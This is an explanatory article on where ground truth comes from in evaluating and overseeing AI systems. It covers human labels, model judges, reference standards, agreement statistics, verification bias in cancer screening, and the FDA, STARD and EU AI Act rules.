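# Ground truth for human oversight of learned systems: human labels, model judges and independent standards

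## Ground truth, labels and reference standards

Ground truth is the set of values that people treat as correct when they train or check a learned system, which is a program that got its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers score a program that reads mammograms against a list of which patients had cancer, and a program that answers exam questions against an answer key. Without ground truth, the people overseeing a system can describe what it does but cannot say how often it is wrong.

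So the source of the list matters a good deal. Traditionally, people look at each item and write down an answer. Developers now also use large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, for much of this grading. In some fields, a test, a proof or a later event can establish the answer without relying on anyone's opinion. All of these sources can be wrong, and the methods for finding out how wrong rely on a few terms, mostly borrowed from measurement science and medicine.

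### From aerial photographs to labels

Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, uses the Oxford English Dictionary to trace the phrase "ground truth" to a poem of 1833, where it meant a fundamental truth. The technical sense comes from remote sensing, the measurement of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. The earliest examples Woodhouse could find are papers on aerial reconnaissance from early 1964, now in the CIA's online archive. One of them used the term for a complete record of conditions at the target: hourly weather reports for the day before the flight, flash photographs, and an analysis of every exposed material in the area. Civilian scientists were using the term in print by 1965.

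In practice, ground truth meant observations that people made on site. *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing* (Hoffer, 1971) described a Purdue University team that flew cameras and scanners over the university's experimental farm and also walked the fields, recording species, row width and crop height. When two plots of the same crop looked different from the air, the researchers guessed the cause and checked with the agronomist in charge of those plots. They learned that ground readings can go out of date quickly. In studies of water temperature, a two-hour gap between the surface reading and the overflight was enough to matter. Hoffer also reported that the term "ground truth" had already "fallen into disfavor", partly because collection errors had sometimes made the ground truth false. He preferred "surface observations", but that term did not catch on.

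Computer science adopted the term "ground truth" without the field visits it originally involved. Tollmann (2024), in *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture*, notes that the dictionary's evidence includes a 1977 source in which the ground truth for a procedure was itself an image, and argues that "ground" has become a metaphor in machine learning. Woodhouse counted roughly 6,100 remote sensing articles that used the term and more than 27,000 in other disciplines, most of them in computer science and engineering.

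Jaton (2017), in *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, shows that marking images by hand took the place of the field visit. Jaton spent two years in a European image-processing laboratory and described how researchers in that field build a detection program. They collect images, and people mark by hand whatever the program is supposed to find. The researchers store the images with the marks and call the result the ground truth. They design the program on one part of it and score the program on the rest, without checking the marks against anything else.

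Using human labels as ground truth does little harm for faces and cars, since people rarely disagree about what a car is. It was harder for saliency, the part of a picture that first draws the eye. In 1998 the researchers who tried the first saliency program on ordinary photographs wrote that they had no objective reference to compare it with. Jaton describes how Liu and colleagues constructed one in 2007. They gathered 130,099 images and kept the 20,840 that, in their view, contained a single salient object. Three workers drew a rectangle around that object in each image, and the researchers kept the roughly 13,000 images in which the three rectangles had 80% of their pixels in common. For 5,000 of those, nine more workers drew rectangles, and the average of the nine became the right answer. The resulting "truth" is agreement among labellers, on pictures that the researchers had selected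 because labellers agreed about them. It may be good for training a photo-cropping tool, but it isn't an independent check like visiting a field to see whether the crop is corn.

### Target, label and reference standard

Much confusion about ground truth comes from using one phrase for several things.

The **target** is the property that oversight is meant to establish, such as whether an answer is correct or a tumour is malignant. Some targets are easy to define. Woodhouse wants to retire the term "ground truth" but makes an exception for categories like wheat and barley, which a person standing in the field can identify. Forest canopy height, however, has at least seven definitions, which can differ by several metres for the same stand of trees, so someone must choose a definition before careful measurement can help. Checking whether a sum is right requires no such choice, but judging whether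 a summary is good seems to require one.

The choice of target can change a system's score considerably. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), which argues that every ground truth is a human construction, describes a program that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. Its developers then regrouped the same pixels into 5 broader classes and trained a new program, which reached 92%. Neither figure is the true accuracy, and people choosing a landing site for a rover would have to decide whether they need the distinctions lost in the broader classes.

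A **label** is a value that a person or a model assigns to one item. Labels can be mistaken, and they can also lose information. Högberg and colleagues describe a much-used dataset of mushrooms labelled edible or poisonous on the basis of a field guide. The compilers grouped species of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones and kept no record of which they were. This grouping is sensible for people deciding what to eat, but a researcher testing whether a program can recognise poison cannot tell how many of the "poisonous" labels mean only that the species' edibility is unknown.

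A **reference standard** is the best available method of establishing the target, against which people compare other methods. This definition is close to the one in a glossary from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The best available method can still be imperfect. For example, only an autopsy can settle some diagnoses with certainty, so doctors treating a living patient have to use something else. The glossary gives "ground truth" as a synonym, but it helps to distinguish the two, because a reference standard is a method, such as a biopsy, and ground truth is the set of values recorded in a dataset. In a dataset of tumours, those values may have come from biopsies or from one radiologist's quick look.

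Foody (2024), in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, observes that assessors usually assume their reference data are perfect, that this is rarely true, and that errors in the data can make measured accuracy very different from real accuracy. The measured figure can be too low or too high. Suppose a program answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and 90% of the reference labels are also correct. If the two sets of mistakes are independent, the program and the labels agree on 82% of the questions (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong), so the program's measured accuracy is lower than its real accuracy of 90%. If the mistakes fall on the same questions, the program and the labels agree on everything, and its measured accuracy is 100%.

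An **independent standard** is a reference standard that depends on neither the system being judged nor the labels being checked. Remote sensing had this rule early. *Ground Truth Sampling and LANDSAT Accuracy Assessment*, a paper on classifying satellite images for a power plant siting study, treats the method of determining ground truth independently of the satellite data as the key factor in any accuracy assessment. Independence depends on how the standard was produced as well as what kind of standard it is. A set of software tests can serve as an independent standard if an engineer wrote it from the specification. But if the model that wrote the program also wrote the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding.

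### Where ground truth comes from

Each way of obtaining ground truth involves observing one thing and assuming others. The table covers the sources that overseers of AI systems use most.

| Source | What it observes | What its user takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| One person's label | One reader's judgement of the item, on one occasion | That the reader understood the question, knew enough to answer it and was paying attention |
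| Expert panel | Several specialists' judgements, and where they differ | That shared training has not led them all to the same mistake, and that a vote or discussion settles differences correctly |
| Model judge (a model that grades another model's outputs) | The output, plus any instructions or reference answer in the prompt | That the judge can tell correct from incorrect on this kind of item, and that style does not sway it |
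| Executable test | What a program does on chosen inputs | That the inputs cover the cases that matter and the expected results are right |
| Formal proof | That a statement follows from its assumptions, step by step | That the formal statement matches what people wanted, and that the proof checker works |
| Planted error | Whether a reviewer finds a fault that somebody inserted on purpose | That inserted faults are about as hard to find as natural ones |
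| Recorded outcome | What happened afterwards, such as a biopsy result or a repaid loan | That the record is accurate, and that cases with a record resemble cases without one |

The first three rows are opinions, whether from humans or machines. They can still be useful, and for many targets nothing else exists, but checking one against another may show only that they agree, not that they are correct. A project can test whether individual labellers are paying attention by hiding items with known answers among the real ones, but this doesn't help when the experts who wrote the answers were mistaken. The opinions may also be sound but concern the wrong thing. For example, a hospital study of five AI tools found that high scores against expert labels did not carry over into practice.

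The other four rows can supply an independent standard, but each gives certainty only on a narrower question. As an example of planted errors, Högberg and colleagues mention researchers who inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans to see whether programs and people would detect them. The researchers knew exactly where each inserted nodule was but not whether the surrounding tissue contained real tumours, so a reviewer who flagged some other spot might have been wrong or might have found one. Recorded outcomes cover only some cases. A bank learns whether a borrower repaid only if it made the loan, so it has no outcome to check for applicants it turned down.

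### Reliability and validity

**Reliability** is how consistently a source judges the same item. **Validity** is how well its verdicts match the target. Measurement science similarly distinguishes precision, which concerns random scatter, from trueness, which concerns consistent bias away from the true value.

Reliability is the easier of the two to measure because it needs no reference standard. An overseer can give the same item to one rater twice, or to two raters, and compare the labels. Experts are often less reliable than outsiders expect. Högberg and colleagues point out that radiologists disagree about the same scan, and that a single radiologist may read it differently a second time.

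Low reliability limits validity. Suppose a radiologist labels each scan in a set "malignant" or "benign" on two occasions, and the two labels differ for 20% of the scans. One of the two labels must be wrong for each of those scans, so at least 10% of all the labels are wrong. High reliability does not guarantee high validity, because a source can repeat the same error every time.

Woodhouse gives a good example of a source that was consistent but wrong. Climate scientists measure the albedo of the Greenland ice, which is the share of sunlight it reflects, using satellites and automatic weather stations. The stations measure it from under three metres up, with an uncertainty below 5%. Researchers had treated them as ground truth and tended to blame the satellite when the two differed. But a station's sensor covers at most 346 square metres, and one pixel of the satellite image covers about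 214,000. When Ryan and colleagues flew a drone over the ground in between, they found that the stations overestimated the albedo of the wider area by up to 10%, because uneven terrain darkened the ice beyond the sensor's view. The stations were measuring their own patches properly, but the satellite was the better source for the albedo of a whole pixel.

A model judge can fail in the same way. If it passes any confidently worded answer, it might give identical verdicts on every rerun, but those verdicts would reliably measure the answer's tone rather than its correctness.

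### Sensitivity and specificity

With a reference standard in hand, an overseer can measure validity directly. A single accuracy figure hides too much, because a judge can make two kinds of mistake with different consequences. It can reject a correct item or pass an incorrect one. Taking "correct" as the positive class:

sensitivity = correct items that the judge passes / all correct items

specificity = incorrect items that the judge rejects / all incorrect items

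In medicine, "positive" usually means that a test found disease, so a missed tumour lowers sensitivity. Here "positive" means "correct", so a missed mistake lowers specificity instead. For an overseer who mainly worries about bad outputs getting through, specificity is the first number to check.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct. It passes 720 of the correct answers and rejects 140 of the 200 incorrect ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.70. Of the 780 answers it passes, 60 are wrong, or about 8%. Suppose the same judge then grades a harder batch, in which only 200 of 1,000 answers are correct, and both rates hold. It passes 180 correct answers and 240 incorrect ones. More than half of the answers it passes are now wrong, and its pass rate of 42% is over twice the true rate of 20%. Because these results depend on the mix of answers as well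 as on the judge, a figure like "92% of passed answers were correct" does not transfer from one system to another.

Sensitivity and specificity also have to be reported together. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, but it would still be right 80% of the time on the first batch.

### Kappa

Often there is no reference standard yet, only two raters and the question of how far they agree. Raw agreement flatters them when one answer is much more common than the other, since two people who nearly always say "fine" will mostly match whatever they are looking at. **Kappa** is agreement after subtracting the amount expected by chance:

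kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would produce.

Two raters check 100 outputs for errors. Each flags 10, but they have only 5 flagged outputs in common, so each rater confirms half of the other's flags. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither flagged, so observed agreement is 90%. If each rater had placed 10 flags at random, both would flag a given output with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and neither would flag it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

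Two raters who agree on 90 of 100 outputs can have very different kappas, depending on how many outputs each one flags. If each flags 50, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If one flags 10 and the other flags none because they have stopped reading, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

Because kappa depends on how common the flagged class is, it is hard to compare across datasets. In remote sensing, where researchers have long used kappa to score maps, some specialists want the field to stop using it for that purpose. Kappa is still useful for spotting agreement between raters that chance could explain, provided it isn't treated as a measure of validity. Two raters with the same misconception can reach a kappa of 1. In the worked example, one rater must be wrong on each of the 10 outputs where the two differ, but we can't tell from their labels how many of the other 90 they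 both got wrong.

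## Choosing what to check a system against

Before collecting any labels, an overseer has to decide what will count as the right answer. That means defining the target, then finding the source that comes closest to it among those the project can afford and get in time.

People often don't define what a system should predict because the target seems obvious. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, give the example of software that picks out good job candidates. Developers commonly train it on records of who passed all their interviews, but an employer presumably wants people who will do the job well for years, and they may be different people. Interview results arrive within weeks and cover everyone the company interviewed, whereas performance reviews take years and exist only for the people it hired. A developer may reasonably settle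 for interview results, but the software will then learn to predict interviewers' opinions, and its accuracy score will measure only how well it does that.

Some targets have a more direct source of ground truth. To label a storm as highly damaging or not, developers can use the volume of insurance claims and government payouts. These figures don't depend on any forecaster's judgement, though they miss damage that nobody insured or compensated.

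It helps to write the target as a question with a definite answer, such as "Did this woman have breast cancer on the day of her mammogram?" An overseer can then ask, for each possible source, how its answer might differ from the true one, how long the answer takes to get, what it costs and which cases the source leaves out.

### Five tools in one hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 observing the radiology department of a major US hospital for *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021). They followed 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, who were deciding which AI tools to adopt. The researchers sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews. The managers chose five tools for pilot studies, largely because the developers had reported high accuracy.

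Four of the five accuracy figures were values of AUC, short for "area under the curve". AUC is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan labelled diseased than to a randomly chosen scan labelled healthy. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. Because AUC depends on which scans are labelled diseased, an AUC calculated from radiologists' labels measures how well the tool reproduces those labels. The brain tumour tool had a similar score for how much its outlines overlapped with experts' outlines.

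| Tool and task | Reported score | Developers' ground truth | Hospital's standard in the pilot | External check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour: outline three regions on an MRI scan | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 | Outlines by one of four experts, revised and approved by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist | None; several methods exist and give inconsistent results |
| Bone age: estimate a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two radiologists | None; doctors use several atlases and methods |
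| Chest triage: sort X-rays into 14 disease categories | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 categories, 0.85 for the other | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists | CT scan or follow-up studies |
| Mammogram: mark regions as malignant or benign | 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists | Biopsy within 120 days | Mainly one radiologist's reading | Biopsy, further imaging or long-term records |
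| Breast ultrasound: classify a lesion that a doctor has marked | 0.88, about 0.05 above radiologists | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis after one year | One radiologist's reading for most cases; biopsy or three-month follow-up for the rest | Biopsy, further imaging or long-term outcomes |

None of the five tools met expectations. The brain tumour tool marked part of the scalp as tumour and missed important parts of the real one, and a manager called its work "atrocious". The bone age tool often disagreed with the hospital's own specialists. The managers looked for an explanation and came to doubt the labels, including the ones they had just made. When they projected one of their own tumour outlines on a screen, they found patchy areas in the middle. In a long debate afterwards, they described very different ways of drawing the same borders.

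Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the failures to the fact that labels record what experts conclude but not how they reach the conclusion. A radiologist who is unsure about a mammogram compares it with earlier ones, looks at the patient's history, orders an ultrasound or asks a colleague. Radiologists use these practices to cope with the fact that individual readings are often wrong. The tools drew on little of this. The ultrasound tool, for example, worked from two cropped images.

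The mammogram tool's developers also withheld each patient's earlier images from the radiologists they tested it against, so that people and software would see the same thing. According to the study, skipping those images in ordinary work would count as malpractice. The tool's 0.11 lead was therefore over radiologists working without evidence they would normally insist on.

The explanation is plausible, but it fits some of the tools better than others. For the two breast tools, the developers had relied on biopsies, or on a diagnosis a year later, and it was the hospital that fell back on one radiologist's reading for most cases. If the tool and that radiologist disagreed, either could have been at fault. One manager reported many cases in which the mammogram tool was wrong and many in which the radiologist was. The disappointing results for these two tools may reflect the hospital's standard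 as much as the tools. (The 2023 article describes a breast tool whose developers took a panel's reading of a single mammogram as ground truth, which is hard to square with the biopsies listed in the 2021 paper. Perhaps the panel supplied only the human scores for comparison.)

How good a standard needs to be depends on what people will do with the result. The hospital's managers kept exploring the brain tumour, bone age and chest tools but left the future of both breast tools open. They thought their existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that even a flawed tool could improve on it. The chest tool only changed the order in which radiologists read the scans, so the managers could tolerate false alarms as long as it did not miss urgent cases. For breast cancer, they knew what good evidence looked like and that they didn't have it.

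A qualitative study of one hospital can't show how often AI tools perform worse than expected. The managers had picked these five tools for their high scores, and tools picked that way tend to do worse on a second test because some of the high scores are partly luck. The study also can't separate bad labels from other causes of poor results. The hospital had different patients and messier images than the developers. Its managers also decided to count an enlarged heart as normal, although the chest tool's labels counted it as abnormal. The paper reports the pilot results mainly through the managers' reactions, so readers can't compare the hospital's scores with the developers'. The study is useful because it shows how much an accuracy figure can leave out, and how an organisation found this out only after choosing the tools.

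### Four sources for one diagnosis

Cancer diagnosis is a good case for comparing sources of ground truth because whether a patient has cancer is a fact, and several methods can determine it at very different prices.

A radiologist's reading is the cheapest standard to check a system against. Developers can often take it from existing health records, and it covers nearly everyone who had a scan. But Lebovitz and colleagues cite research in which the first reading of mammograms missed up to 12% of breast cancers in the US. A tool trained on such readings will learn some of the misses, and if it is tested against the same kind of reading, finding a cancer that the radiologist missed will count as an error.

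A **panel** of radiologists costs more and removes some of these errors. Suppose each of three radiologists misses 12% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, a majority vote misses only about 4%, because at least two of them would have to miss the same cancer. But some tumours barely show on a mammogram. If these tumours account for every miss, all three radiologists miss the same cancers and the panel still misses 12%. Adding radiologists would not help in that case, and the panel would need other evidence, such as an ultrasound or the patient's earlier scans.

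In a **biopsy**, a doctor removes tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope, so the result does not depend on how the tumour looked on the scan. The needle can miss the tumour and pathologists sometimes disagree, but the larger problem is that most patients never have a biopsy. Doctors can't ethically take tissue from thousands of apparently healthy women to complete a dataset.

**Long-term follow-up** provides a way to check results for many of the patients who had no biopsy. If a woman's mammogram looked clear and she is still free of cancer a year or more later, the scan was probably read correctly. One of the hospital's managers thought it took at least a year to find out whether a negative result was wrong, which makes the pilot's three-month follow-up look short. But a cancer found two years later may not have existed on the day of the scan, and a slow-growing one may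 stay hidden until after the study ends. Some patients never come back, and the clinic can't tell whether they recovered or got worse and went elsewhere.

A sensible standard for whether a woman had cancer on the day of her mammogram is the biopsy result if she had a biopsy and follow-up if she didn't. The ultrasound tool's developers did roughly this. Women without a biopsy still get a weaker check.

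A developer who can't wait a year can use old scans from patients whose later history is already on file. But the FDA's guidance for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), warns that choosing past patients because their images happen to be available can produce an unrepresentative sample. The scanners may also be out of date.

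### When only the suspicious cases get checked

Biopsies cause a further problem because doctors perform them mainly on patients who already look ill. The best evidence is therefore missing for the people a test has cleared, who are the ones in whom it could have missed a cancer. Researchers call this situation partial verification, and the FDA calls the resulting distortion verification bias.

Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms and 100 of them have cancer. A tool flags 1,000 scans, and every woman with a flagged scan has a biopsy. Nobody else does. The true position, which the hospital can't see in full, is this:

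| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all biopsied | 80 | 920 |
| Not flagged, none biopsied | 20 | 8,980 |

The tool catches 80 of the 100 cancers. The hospital's records contain only the 80 cancers that biopsies confirmed, and the tool flagged all of them. If the hospital treats every woman without a biopsy as healthy, it will conclude that the tool catches 100% of cancers. It would reach the same figure for a much worse tool that flagged only 10 of the 100 cancers, because its records would then contain only those 10.

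Testing against the records also penalizes any system that is more accurate than they are. If a new tool flags the same 1,000 scans and 15 of the 20 missed cancers, a researcher who tests it on the old records will count those 15 as false alarms, so the tool will score worse for having found them.

The remedy is to check some of the cases the tool cleared. Suppose the hospital takes a random tenth of the 9,000 unflagged women and follows them closely enough to establish who had cancer. On average it will find 2 cancers among the 900. Each woman in the sample represents ten unflagged women, so the hospital estimates 20 missed cancers and a detection rate of 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%. Without this weighting, a researcher who pooled all the checked cases would count 82 cancers, 80 of them flagged, and overstate the detection rate as 98%.

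An estimate based on two cases is unreliable. There is about a one-in-eight chance that the sample contains none of the 20 missed cancers, which would return the estimate to 100%. If the sample happens to contain four, the estimate falls to 67%. Checking more cases helps. So does checking a larger share of the scans that the tool nearly flagged, where missed cancers are more likely, as long as each case is weighted to account for its chance of selection. The sample must also be random, because women who have a biopsy despite a clear scan often do so after finding a lump, and they don't represent women who noticed nothing.

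The same problem arises in overseeing language models. If a model judge screens a chatbot's answers and people review only the ones it flags, they learn how many of its flags are wrong but nothing about the bad answers it passed. This is much easier to fix than in medicine, because reviewing a random sample of the passed answers takes only reviewers' time.

### What official bodies ask for

None of the main regulatory and reporting texts described here requires an independent standard in general. The FDA explicitly accepts expert labels in its guidance. Under the main reporting checklist for medical tests, researchers can choose their own standard as long as they describe it. The relevant articles of the EU AI Act contain no method for establishing the right answer.

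The FDA issued the current version of its guidance in September 2022. It isn't binding, and it applies to software that points out possible abnormalities, so it leaves out software that makes diagnoses or sorts urgent cases. The guidance allows a reference standard to rest on any of these:

- the output of another device
- an established clinical determination, such as a biopsy or laboratory test
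- a follow-up scan
- another kind of follow-up examination
- the interpretation of one or more clinicians

The FDA asks developers to justify their choice of standard. If they rely on clinicians, it also asks how many there were, what qualifications and experience they had, what instructions and patient information they received, and how the developers combined conflicting opinions. The clinicians who set the standard should not also be readers in the study that tests the software. This provides some independence, because no reader is scored against their own judgment, but both groups may still be looking at the same images with the same training. In a companion document, the FDA notes that the way developers establish the standard can affect the reported performance, and says they should settle on the method before the evaluation begins. Otherwise a developer could try several standards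 and report only the one that makes the software look best.

The FDA also published a broader draft on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. In April 2026, the head of its devices centre said the agency still planned to issue a final version, MedTech Dive reported.

Researchers who publish studies of medical tests have a separate checklist called STARD. The 2015 version asks them to describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it and to explain why they chose it over any alternatives. They should also report whether the people applying the standard knew the result of the test under study, and how they handled patients with missing results. Those answers would reveal much of the trouble in the mammogram example. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension for AI, adds items on datasets, the AI tool and its evaluation, and bias and fairness. Both checklists are rules about disclosure,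 so a study that used one radiologist's opinion as ground truth can comply by saying so clearly.

The EU AI Act will be binding on "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and medicine. Under Article 10, one of three articles that bear on ground truth, developers must manage how they label their data and state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which comes close to requiring them to define the target. The data must also be free of errors "to the best extent possible", but the article doesn't specify what developers should compare the labels with to find errors.

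Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and obliges developers to declare that accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. A developer could apparently declare an AUC of 0.93 without saying whether it was measured against biopsies or one radiologist's judgments, although a buyer would need to know. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system in use be able to interpret its output, override it and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too readily. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The second person adds another opinion but may be comparing the same blurry photographs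 as the first.

None of the three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand, partly because the technical standards that developers need to comply were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the second group includes medical devices. The Commission may limit some of the requirements where a product's own safety law gives equal or better protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases. The technical standards may eventually cover reference standards in more detail than the articles do.

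### Questions with no fact to check

The woman in the cancer example either had the disease on the day of her mammogram or did not, even if nobody ever finds out. Other targets are less definite. A brain tumour presumably has an edge, but doctors can't see exactly where it lies in a living patient, and their methods of drawing it give different results. Bone age is closer to a convention. Radiologists estimate it by comparing an X-ray of a child's hand with reference images in an atlas, and the answer can depend on which atlas they use. The developer can still set a clear target by naming the atlas. The tool's estimate is then right or wrong according to that atlas, and doctors can debate separately whether the atlas is a good one.

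Questions of taste may lack even an agreed convention. Suppose 70 of 100 readers of a magazine prefer one poem to another. The vote is weak evidence that the poem is better, and the 30 who disagreed haven't necessarily made a mistake. But it is direct evidence of which poem the magazine's readers prefer, because their opinions are what is being measured. The usual doubts about surveys remain, such as whether the 100 resemble the rest of the readership, and the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Asking about preferences instead of quality is often the best option available, provided the developer reports the result as a finding about preferences. Some items will still have several reasonable ratings, which also makes model judges harder to test.

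Questions about contested policies usually mix facts and values. If someone asks a chatbot whether a city should charge drivers to enter the centre, the answer depends partly on what happened to traffic in cities that tried it, which an overseer can check against records. It also depends on how to weigh the cost to drivers against cleaner air for residents, which records can't settle. An overseer can ask supporters of each side whether the chatbot described their position fairly, and can test whether it applies the same standards when the parties' names are swapped. These checks can expose false claims and unequal treatment, but they can't identify the right policy.

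The company that runs the chatbot may avoid the question by adopting a rule, such as having the chatbot set out the main arguments without recommending a side. Reviewers can then check whether the chatbot followed the rule, and tests, proofs and planted errors can help with the parts that are precise enough. But someone chose the rule, and a 99% score for following it is no evidence that they chose the right one.

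## Collecting human labels and measuring their reliability

For many targets, human labels are the best standard a project can get. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on labelling quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They argue that labelling is a form of measurement and needs the same checks as any other, but that most teams only show that their raters agree.

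### From written criteria to a final label

Labelling starts with written criteria that define each label and cover borderline cases. They must also specify how much material gets one label. One of the interviewed researchers was coding trial transcripts for stereotypes about women. Speakers kept interrupting each other, so raters could not tell whether to code an exchange once or three times. The team decided to give each longer passage a single code because that would improve agreement. But they could then no longer count how often a listener heard the same stereotype repeated, which may matter more.

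Raters also need a "cannot tell" option. Without it, a guess about a blurry photograph looks the same in the data as a confident judgement about a sharp one.

Masakhane's *annotation quality control* guide recommends a small pilot to find unclear instructions, difficult cases and raters whose labels differ sharply from everyone else's. If raters keep confusing two categories, the team can rewrite the definitions or merge the categories. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots respond when a user disputes their answer. Two experts labelled 100 responses, and the hardest part was deciding whether the chatbot had kept its claim, softened it, dropped it or replaced it. Kappa on that question was 0.54, and it rose to 0.67 when the researchers merged "kept" with "softened" and "dropped" with "replaced". As with the Mars terrain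 classes, merging loses detail, because the broader labels no longer show which chatbots backed down partway.

In the main round, at least two people label each item without seeing each other's answers. They should not see a model's answer first either. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers labelled text, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels closer to the model's. Models then scored much higher when tested against those labels. A project that wants a model's help can show raters its output only after they have made their own judgement, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did.

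Someone then has to settle the disagreements. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, used 32 raters, who first had to score at least 95% on a 100-item test. Two of them coded each paper, and a third person ruled on any differences. Before the ruling, the pairs agreed on the main field 89.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. However, the public data count a pair as agreeing whenever the disagreement log has no entry for it, so any unlogged dispute would raise both figures.

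With three raters, a project can use the majority label unless all three choose different labels. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three native speakers judged what kind of knowledge each of 500 test questions required, and on 23 questions they gave three different answers. The researchers left those questions out of their main comparison rather than let a model break the ties. This kept the human standard independent of the models under test but removed some of the hardest questions.

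Raters and adjudicators should record their reasons as well as their labels. When two raters disagree, their reasons let an adjudicator see whether one misread the item or they interpreted the rule differently. Recorded reasons also let someone challenge a label a year later without having to reconstruct why it was chosen.

### Measuring agreement among several raters

The basic form of kappa compares two raters who have both labelled every item. Large projects rarely work that way. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, explains that Fleiss' kappa handles three or more raters but requires the same number of labels on each item. **Krippendorff's alpha** is the better choice when some labels are missing or when the labels form a scale, such as marks from 1 to 5. It works from disagreement:

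alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha uses the same scale as kappa. Suppose three raters check four outputs, and two of the labels are missing:

| Output | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| 2 | pass | pass | – |
| 3 | fail | fail | pass |
| 4 | – | fail | fail |

Only output 3 has disagreement. Two of its three pairs of labels differ, and it has three of the ten labels, so observed disagreement is 2/3 × 3/10 = 0.20. The ten labels are six passes and four fails, so two drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × (6/10) × (4/9), or about 0.53. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.53, or about 0.63.

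When labels are ratings on a numeric scale, alpha can count small disagreements less than large ones. One option is to square the difference between two ratings, so that a 4 against a 5 counts as a disagreement of 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

James recommends reporting a confidence interval with any agreement figure and warns that no cut-off for "good" agreement suits every task. In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) asked three people a fairly clear yes-or-no question, whether chatbots had refused requests to help with research misconduct, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.88. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), raters looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion, and alpha ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches under the same guidelines. The researchers attributed most of that variation to who was on the rating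 team.

A single rater can greatly change how much a group agrees. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced raters gave the same answer on 62% of items. In the next round, a new rater joined two returning ones, and the figure fell to 39%. The new rater saw stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the other two saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The new rater may have misunderstood the criteria, or the others may have stopped noticing milder cases, but the agreement figures aren't enough to tell which.

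Harvey and colleagues list five causes of bad labels: a rater's mistake, unclear instructions, too little information in the item, a question that depends on personal values, and raters unsuited to the task. Each needs a different remedy. For example, retraining raters won't fix vague instructions, and refusing to pay them for the resulting labels is unfair and won't fix the instructions either.

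A helpful but neglected check is to give raters the same item again some weeks later. Raters who change their label may have been careless or unsure, while those who repeat a label that differs from their colleagues' probably read the rule differently or hold a different opinion. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported this kind of check.

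### Why agreement is not correctness

Two raters can agree because they share a blind spot, or because they take the same shortcut when applying a vague rule. Suppose the instructions are to mark a claim as supported if it "has a good source", and both raters pass any claim that cites a journal article, without opening the article. Their kappa could be close to 1, but their labels would show only which claims cite a journal article.

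Raters can also agree because one defers to the other. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which specialists checked research reports written by AI. Second raters from even a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Agreement between annotators is still evidence that a label is correct. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled German-language TikTok material for hate speech, with an alpha of only 0.43 in the main round. An outside expert then relabelled 120 items without seeing the workers' answers. The expert matched the majority label on 88.3% of all the items and on 96.3% of those with unanimous labels. Unanimous labels were therefore more dependable, at least as judged by this one expert.

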